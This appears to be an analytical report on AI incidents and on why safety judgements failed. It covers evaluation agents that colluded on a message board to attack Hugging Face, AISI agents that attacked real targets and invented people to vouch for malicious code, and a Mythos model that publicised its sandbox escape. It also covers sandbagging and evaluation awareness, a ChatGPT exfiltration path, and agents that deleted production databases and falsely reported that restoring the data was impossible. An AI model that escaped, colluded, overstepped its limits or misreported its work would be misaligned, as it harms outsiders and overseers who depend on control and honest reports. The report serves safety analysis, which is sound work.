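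The agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Many had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. This makes it harder to attribute the incident to a few unusual runs. It also makes OpenAI's failure to notice the board more serious, since an agent that found the board was likely to join the attack.

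Readers can learn much less about the missed warnings from the investigation. OpenAI set its period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events of May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the quality of its response. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published and did not try to confirm it. They did, however, see the transcript of the first agent believed to have become an administrator in June, in which the agent discovers a message board. The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for what its staff knew and decided in May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

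The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Because the records were so long, they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The investigators caught the model making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

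These limits affect the exact figures more than the overall conclusion. The investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that the transcripts cover the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Even if the figures were off by a few per cent, hundreds of agents would still have attacked an outside company.

### How far misplaced trust explains it

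OpenAI's report lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks its controls were meant to address, and does not say that the company thought escape was impossible. It describes the controls as a balance between security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI also monitored the research network for intrusions, which would have made little sense if it had ruled them out. That monitoring produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The blogger thezvi, in *What Happened*, writes that there was "no meaningful supervision in the first place". This is too strong for the network, but close to the truth for the agents' reasoning, which no monitor was reading.

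OpenAI still seems to have trusted the isolation more than it should have. It ran the models without filters in an environment whose shared service could reach the internet, and it monitored their reasoning less than that of its internal coding agents. Those choices make sense if OpenAI expected the sandbox to hold. The restart on 7 July suggests it was similarly confident in the rebuilt package service.

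In May, however, the team that saw forbidden internet access had direct evidence that the isolation had failed, so misplaced trust doesn't explain what happened then. On 27 June the responders likewise knew that agents were using the package service to move through the network.

Poor escalation explains those weeks better, and OpenAI partly accepts this explanation. Its blog post says that weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The post also admits a fault by saying that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have", which could describe bad luck.

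Much information can be lost when warnings stay with the people who first receive them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that many agents are cooperating to get around their limits, and that the observation in May, the alert in June and the compromise in July are independent and each ten times as likely if the agents are cooperating. Knowing about one of these events should raise the estimate to about 9%, while knowing about all three should raise it to about 91%. Three groups that each knew about only one could reasonably conclude that cooperation was unlikely, even though the company as a whole had strong evidence of it.

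Escalation can't be the whole explanation either, because the people handling the incident knew by 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the evaluations were running again two days later.

Split responsibility may help explain this. A security team that finds a hijacked package service will look for the flaw and patch it. When agents cooperate to evade their restrictions, there is also a problem with the model's behaviour. A patch doesn't correct that behaviour, and other specialists would normally study it. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". It is now specifying which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that these responsibilities had been unclear, although OpenAI does not say so directly.

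*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a 29 September report in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier. They were worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw messages describing the employees' concerns, and the employees said that no new security measures followed.

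If this report is accurate, executives had heard that the monitoring was inadequate and chose speed. They would then have accepted a risk rather than overlooked it or thought it impossible. But the report doesn't show that the same pressure affected the on-call staff on 27 June or whoever approved the restart. Either haste or a belief that the repair had worked could explain a restart one day later. There is also not enough evidence to call this normalization of deviance.

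Trust in the isolation best explains why the evaluations had so little monitoring, and poor escalation best explains why the warnings of May and June had no effect. Confidence in the repair was probably the main reason for the restart, and split responsibility was the most likely reason nobody looked beyond the repair. Pressure could have contributed at every stage, but the public evidence ties it only to the earlier emails.

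The on-call notes from 27 June and the grounds for approving the restart would help to explain the staff's decisions. If the staff wrote in the notes that the agents could get no further than the package service, they were relying on the isolation, whereas if they wrote that stopping would delay a release, they were responding to pressure. OpenAI's August accounts include neither the notes nor the grounds for approval. California alleges in a lawsuit that the company has refused to give the state detailed information about its incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

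## Risk judgements that outlived the models they were made for

Anthropic and OpenAI had incidents in environments that were less closed than their designers believed. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had one in an environment it had deliberately left open. The network worked as intended, but the models had changed.

Whether a setup is safe enough depends partly on the model inside it, though people often state the conclusion as if it depended only on the setup. Suppose internet access makes each test run $100 more useful, and an agent that attacked an outsider would do $1 million of damage. Access is then worth granting if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 10,000 per run. With a model that attacks once in 100,000 runs, the expected damage is $10 per run, so the testers are right to grant access. If they then switch to a model that attacks once in 1,000 runs, the expected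 damage rises to $1,000 per run and access is no longer justified. Inspecting the network settings would not reveal the problem, because the settings haven't changed.

### Internet access at the AI Security Institute

AISI made 122 runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network on which models practise attacks, with an existing one. The runs used virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems. The agents could use the open internet to download tools, and the developers' filters against dangerous hacking were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and AISI writes in its technical report, quoted by Willison, that the internet access was "not due to sandbox escape".

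In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from the cases, but writes that in several of them harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

The risk varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. If the institute had tested only those five, it could have used the rule of three to put their rate of such behaviour below about 7%, but that estimate would not have applied to Mythos 5.

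Differences between the models may not explain all of this. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts in public places where later agents found and used them. Errors in some prompts also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts.

AISI admits that it did not revisit its acceptance of open access quickly enough. Its judgement about which instructions the agents needed had also gone out of date. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

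AISI had reasons to reconsider the open connection before the tests began. Its results from April and May, described below, showed that models were becoming much better at hacking. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned behaviour at AISI started. AISI's summary of the incident does not mention whether this news led anyone to reconsider the connection. According to the summary, AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the means to restrict access.

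Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents without filters attacked real targets. The attacks are easier to call unsurprising in hindsight, because most runs went as intended, including every run by five of the seven models. Someone who had watched only those five could reasonably have expected no trouble.

AISI found out through general security monitoring, which flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, whereas OpenAI's responders had taken five and a half hours to begin stopping theirs on 19 July. But the behaviour at AISI had been going on since 25 July. Because internet access was allowed, the monitor raised the alarm only when an agent used the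 anonymity network. Otherwise, AISI might have first heard of the attack from its targets.

A monitor built for the evaluation could have compared each action with what the task permitted, and flagged or blocked any it did not allow. AISI is now introducing such monitoring. It also intends to justify internet access case by case instead of granting it by default, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

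### A requested escape and an unrequested post

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had described a test of an early version of the model. A simulated user gave the model a secured sandbox computer and told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. The sandbox was meant to reach only a few predetermined services, but the model gained broad internet access and sent the message. The researcher was in a park and learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

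The model then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but technically public websites. Anthropic calls this a concerning, "unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success".

The test did not show that the model could run outside Anthropic's control. The sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model, and the model did not show that it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

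Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, write that the model escaped and then publicised its success, but they leave out that the user had told it to escape, which makes the escape sound like the model's own idea. The escape is evidence of what the model could do when instructed. Nobody had told it to publicise its success, so its posts are better evidence of what it might do on its own. The posts are also more relevant to AISI's later incident, in which the agents already had internet access and did not need to escape.

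Anthropic's account doesn't mention any alarm alerting the researcher before the email arrived. The researcher's surprise suggests that success seemed unlikely, or at least unlikely so soon, but it doesn't show that anyone thought it impossible.

A different judgement about the same model seems to have been mistaken from the beginning. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, and later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk at the time. Its automated audits were poor at imitating the long sessions on networked computers where the worst behaviour occurred, so repeating them every month would not have helped much. AISI's judgement, by contrast, may have been right for the earlier models, and repeating the assessment for each new generation could have exposed the change.

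The *System Card* also reports that outside testers found an early version very good at escaping from sandboxes with known weaknesses or configuration errors. That version found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. These were different models in a different environment, so the April result may still be true of the version tested. But by July it was wrong to infer from that result that AI models in general couldn't find new ways out.

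### DeepMind's case that its models could not scheme harmfully

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an unusually explicit inability argument in 2025. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. As Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarise it, the argument has two parts:

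- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both statements are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims, so there is no need to prove that its intentions are good, which would be harder. The argument can still hold if one statement is wrong, because lacking either ability is enough. As with layers of defence, though, this helps less if both statements can fail together, and a more capable model may gain both abilities at once.

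Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines situational awareness as a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it is running in, and stealth as its ability to get around basic oversight. Google is concerned about sabotage of code, research and decisions.

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro on eleven awareness challenges and four stealth challenges. In one awareness challenge, the model must write a long answer, but a setting limits its length. The model succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes the setting. In one stealth challenge, it works as a customer support agent that could resolve more requests by breaking the rules, while a separate system periodically checks on it. To get the highest score, the model must work out how the checks operate and break the rules accordingly.

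Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. Google concluded that, even without extra safeguards, it could still rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The scores were similar overall to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, but Gemini 3 Pro did better on a few awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge. It may really have been worse at that task, or the testers may have failed to draw out its full ability.

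The Google report describes the approach as exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The company ran these tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and relied on other tests to show that the final version was not materially more capable. The model had a limited number of attempts at each challenge, usually 50. By the rule of three, 50 failures in 50 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. If a company ran 1,000 copies of a model with that success rate, about 60 would succeed.

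Google relied on the result when it interpreted a more worrying finding by outside testers, that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts thought this very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model lacked sufficient stealth and awareness. That judgement depended on the model's inability, so if a later model had the same tendency to deceive and also passed the challenges, Google would need another reason for thinking it safe.

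Such a model could well appear. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working to give their products many of the abilities that, according to the argument, models lack. A model that understands its setting is more useful. Google seems to expect this too. In April 2026, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" capability level. When a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company.

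Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. A model with enough situational awareness may recognise that it is being tested, and one with enough stealth may fail on purpose undetected. It would then look like a model that has neither ability. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Testers therefore can't assume that a low score reflects a lack of ability, though the finding doesn't show that the model held anything back. In its assessment of weapons risks, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

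### Seven months of simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges show how quickly a claim that AI models are unable to carry out a cyberattack can become outdated. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

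| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
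| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| 1 December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated site with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The model was also still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing. AISI wrote that it couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the test ranges lacked defenders and defensive tools.

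AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence.

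The models had some advantages that a real attacker might not have. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So it is still unknown whether a model could beat active defenders, a question AISI left open in April. But the claim that models can break into only weakly defended networks no longer held by the end of the year.

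Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer." His staff had measured AI hacking ability since 2023 and designed the range themselves, but they still overestimated how long it would last. Other organisations will probably find it at least as hard to predict when a claim that a model can't do something will stop being true.

Google has also had to replace hacking tests that became too easy. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed Google's early-warning threshold. Google then cited preliminary results from 13 new, more realistic challenges, none of which the model could solve from start to finish, and concluded that it was still below the critical level. Using the new set was reasonable, since a complete attack is closer to the harm Google worries about than a single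 step is. But the conclusion that the model was safe enough now depended on the new challenges alone, and a later model might solve those too.

### Inability arguments with an expiry date

A defender of inability arguments can reply that none of this refutes them. DeepMind's argument was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a more capable Gemini 4 doesn't make it false. GPT-5.6 Sol still hasn't succeeded on Zero Energy. On this view, the mistake is applying an old argument to a new model, and an argument is sound if it names one model and lapses when that model is replaced.

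The reply is right about the logic, but anyone making this argument has to specify the exact version of the model, not just its name, along with the tools and computing power available to it. The version of Mythos Preview that failed on Cooling Tower in April had the same name as the one that solved it in May, and a single version can do more with better tools or more computing power. If the testers examined an earlier version, as Google did, they also need evidence that the released one is no more capable.

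The people relying on the argument also have to know when it will run out. Suppose that a model's ability, by some agreed measure, has to increase by a factor of m before it becomes dangerous, and that the ability of new models doubles every T months. The argument can then cover new models for about

T × log₂(m) months

If T is 4 and m is 4, the result is 8 months. Doubling the margin m to 8 adds only 4 months. These figures are illustrative, and AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests that real estimates of T or m may be too generous. A cautious developer would therefore set an earlier date and name the events that should trigger a re-test before then.

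The argument's replacement has to be ready by that date. If a developer needs six months to build monitoring and the argument will hold for only eight more, the work has to start within two months, while the model still seems harmless. If the developer waits until a model passes the test, it will have a dangerous model without monitoring for six months.

The developer must also keep track of which decisions depend on the argument. If AISI had recorded which models its approval of open internet access covered, someone would have had to approve that access again before running Mythos 5.

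Testing takes time and money, and harder tests take more of both. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. A developer can no longer argue that those models cannot compromise a company network without help. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking ability, and AISI's results support that rating. Any case for using them has to rest on the safeguards around them or on their behaviour.

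## Data leaks and tool misuse that safeguards did not expect

Companies that sell AI products put their safeguards where they expect trouble. If a product can email a file to an outsider, its designers may add a dialog asking the user to approve the email, and a log that an administrator can read later. They see no reason to add either to a part of the product that they believe can't send anything. If that part can send data, the product will do so without asking the user and perhaps without recording it.

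A safeguard that covers only some paths works much better against accidents than against attackers. Suppose data can leave a product by ten paths, and nine of them have an approval dialog. If accidental leaks are spread evenly over the paths, the dialogs cover 90% of the leaks. An attacker who knows about the tenth path can avoid the dialogs every time.

### ChatGPT's code environment

ChatGPT can write and run Python code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs in an isolated environment that, according to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, "cannot make external web requests or API calls". (An API lets programs send each other commands.) Customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, can send data to outside services through a separate route, where a dialog shows the user the data and its destination and waits for approval.

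In March 2026, the security company Check Point reported in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* that data could also leave through ChatGPT's code environment. An ordinary attempt to contact the internet from inside the environment failed, as OpenAI intended, but a supporting function that the environment needed to operate could carry information out. Once a conversation contained a hostile instruction, an attacker could receive the user's messages, the contents of uploaded files, or ChatGPT's conclusions about them.

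The researchers built a GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the GPT gave a medical assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not.

The user saw no warning because the product did not class this activity as sharing data and showed its approval dialog only for the official route. The model might have refused to send a patient's details to a stranger, but it assumed that the environment could not send data out, so it did not recognise that it was doing so. Check Point's summary for customers describes the platform, the model and the users as each relying on a reasonable but incomplete assumption. All three assumed that the environment was sealed, so together they gave no more protection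 than one would have. Asking the model did not provide a check either, because its answer depended on the same assumption.

Outside experts shared that belief. In January 2026, a few weeks before the fix, Willison listed the environment's new abilities and noted that it still couldn't make outbound network requests. He was right about ordinary requests, and the sentence on OpenAI's help page may have been literally true all along, since it rules out only web requests and API calls. But security depended on the broader claim that no data could leave. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that a system can block outbound internet access and still have a way out. OpenAI's sealed test containers had a similar weakness in July.

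In this case the warning was never built, and the public accounts don't suggest that anyone had removed a dialog or dismissed an alert. OpenAI told the researchers that it had already identified the underlying problem itself, so it knew for some time that the isolation was incomplete before it finished closing the path on 20 February 2026. Neither company has said how long OpenAI knew.

Check Point says there is no indication that anyone exploited the flaw in the real world. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone could have noticed an attack. Users couldn't have, and Check Point doesn't say which records anyone searched for signs of one. Check Point also sells security products, so its advice that customers add their own layer of protection is partly a sales pitch, though this case supports the advice.

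Closing one path doesn't show that no others remain. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* describes another path, since closed, that Check Point found. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw, since patched, in a setting meant to restrict ChatGPT further.

### The Replit deletion

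Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from requests in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, declared a code freeze several days into an experiment with the agent, instructing it to make no more changes. He also had a written rule that the agent must show changes before implementing them (SFist, 2025). During the freeze, the agent deleted his production database, which held the live data.

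Nothing in the software enforced the freeze, and Lemkin had relied on the agent to obey it. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, so an agent working on the code could also alter the live data. In a post that The Stack quotes, Lemkin asked how anyone could use the product in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database?"

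Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He was setting a standard for the product after the event, so his statement doesn't show that Replit had previously thought such a deletion impossible. Replit had lacked the protection, not relaxed an existing one. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without putting live code at risk.

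The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, the data would have stayed lost. The data was real but belonged to a demonstration app, and Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

### Instructed and enforced limits

An instructed limit is a rule that the model is supposed to follow, such as "make no changes during the freeze". If the model tries to make a change anyway, the change goes through. An enforced limit blocks the attempt whatever the model decides. For example, the model's login might be able to read the production database but not write to it.

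Instructions still help. In Anthropic's replays of its Claude Opus 4.7 incident, an explicit ban stopped the model from touching the real company's site. But an instruction has to work every time, including in long sessions and in situations its author did not foresee. If an agent disregards a freeze on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it matters, it will more likely than not do so at least once in 1,000 such occasions.

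Enforced limits fail too, usually because they cover less than people suppose. ChatGPT's environment, for example, did block ordinary connections. Masad said that separating the development and production databases would prevent a repeat "categorically", meaning that the design would make it impossible. This claim is better than a promise that the agent will obey, because an engineer can test it by trying to alter production data from the development side. It would stop being true if the agent obtained a production login.

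### A deletion with no undo

In spring 2026 an agent got hold of such a login. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that the agent deleted the production database and its attached backups with a single command. The outage lasted 30 hours.

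Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data, that the agent found a long-lived access token, which works like a password for programs, and used it to send the deletion command to Railway's API. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted data immediately and offered no way to undo the command.

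Abdelwahab writes that automated scripts had come to rely on the API carrying out any command from an authenticated user. That arrangement suits a script, whose actions a person has decided in advance, much better than an agent, which may choose a command seconds before sending it. Railway doesn't say that it had thought such a deletion impossible, or that it had considered one. It had built the safeguard for people using the website and never extended it to the API.

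Railway recovered the data and gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to stop "a runaway script or an overeager agent" from destroying data in one step. Tom's Hardware adds that the company is reconsidering how much each access token should permit and changing a display that made backups look unavailable.

An undo period gives people 48 hours to notice a mistake, so nobody has to be paying attention when it happens. A company will notice the loss of its production database almost at once, but it might not miss an old archive for months. The method also works only for damage that can be reversed, such as the deletion of a database that Railway can restore. OpenAI could not have retrieved a patient's medical details from a stranger's server.

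Amazon instead added human review after a smaller incident. The Financial Times reported that AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire, Amazon disputed this, acknowledging one limited disruption in December 2025 and blaming it on a user's mistake in setting access controls. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the claim of a second outage is false. It now requires peer review before anyone gets access to production systems.

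### Do approval prompts protect anyone?

Developers could respond to these cases by making agents ask permission before every step, but vendors say that people who are asked constantly stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

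The acceptance rate alone proves little, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also accept 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and in each session swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) The testers refused only 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

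| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Combining auto mode with the testers' decisions would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least helpful with the commands that the classifier missed.

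Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product more useful. The testers weren't protecting their own work, and an engineer whose production database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain why the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, because the stakes were the same throughout. Growing inattention would explain the drop and would fit the older experiments on automation complacency. The rate could also have fallen because hastier testers got through more prompts.

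Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In these sessions, unlike in the product failures above, users themselves removed an existing check.

The vendors are therefore right that a prompt at every step is a poor safeguard. A prompt forces a pause, but its protection depends on the person reading it. A dangerous path still needs some safeguard, though, and neither ChatGPT's hidden leak nor Railway's immediate deletion came with a warning. People also seem to check more carefully when they are asked less often and about something more substantial. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, although many of them may just prefer a different plan.

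Auto mode is designed to stop incidents like the one at PocketOS, such as an agent using a credential it came across. It did worse on real cases than in the experiment. When Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

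The classifier also checks only the actions its designers send it. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can reverse the edits. These exemptions keep the product fast, and they are probably sensible. But each assumes that a certain kind of action can do little harm. If one of those assumptions is wrong, a more accurate classifier won't help, because the action will never reach it.

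## How a safety case can expose the claims it depends on

In a safety case, a developer can write down an assumption such as "an agent can do little harm by reading files" together with the decisions that depend on it, which makes the assumption easier to question. But the developer can also put an assumption in a part that reviewers seldom check, or leave it out.

### Where an assumption sits in the argument

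A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use", and breaks it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims together support the top claim. Context notes define the terms and limits of the case. Assumptions are statements accepted without argument. Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the scope of a safety case, as conditions under which it holds.

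*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Below it is one sub-claim for each of the three hazards in the hazard log (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), and a context note refers the reader to the log. A reviewer could find all three sub-claims true and still approve an unsafe pump, because the log left out allergic reactions, which earlier pumps had caused. The argument worked only if the pump couldn't cause an allergic reaction, but nobody had written that claim down.

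The same thing can happen with a claim about containment. Suppose a developer plans to test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off, and writes this short safety case:

- **Top claim:** the test does not put outsiders at unacceptable risk.
- **Sub-claim:** the practice machines hold no real data.
- **Sub-claim:** staff will keep any harmful code the model writes in secure storage.
- **Context:** the evaluation environment has no route to the internet.

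An inventory of the machines is the evidence for the first sub-claim, and a storage procedure is the evidence for the second. The context note has no evidence attached, because people who write safety cases usually just state the context. Yet both sub-claims could be true while the model is attacking a stranger's computer.

Hawkins separates the risk argument, which covers only the causes of a hazard and the measures against them, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the risk argument. By this rule, the "no route" note belongs in the risk argument as a sub-claim with its own evidence, because an open route to the internet is one of the possible causes of harm to outsiders. Evidence that the engineers inspected the right copy of the network settings belongs in a confidence argument. Hawkins adds a third kind, the operational argument, for conditions that people have to maintain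 while the system is in use, such as the connection being blocked again after maintenance.

### The Nimrod safety case

An assumption can also cause harm when the safety case never states it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked into a bay that contained a very hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

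BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of Haddon-Cave's review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. People who assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, saw the safety case as paperwork. The review's executive summary describes this assumption as widespread among those involved.

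Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because the aircraft had changed. Engineers extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, so flights before 1989 were no evidence about that danger. The record also contained warnings, as Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

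BAE Systems listed the fire hazard as H73 but did not assess it properly. When the company handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", H73 among them, and it deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The project team later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. According to Army Technology, the project team's leader, Baber, said the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

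On paper, the team judged the fire improbable and tolerable, not impossible, but the grade ended the inquiry just as a claim of impossibility would have. The Nimrod's hazard log listed the fire and marked it as unresolved. Many people still did not pursue it because they believed the aircraft was safe anyway, a belief nobody had to defend in the document.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), lists a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Those who wrote the cases argued that equipment was safe when they should have asked what might make it unsafe, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They also seldom consulted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, very few of whom knew that the Nimrod safety case existed. Haddon-Cave had recommended that the ministry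 write its own short "risk cases" instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry reviewed the idea and rejected it. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

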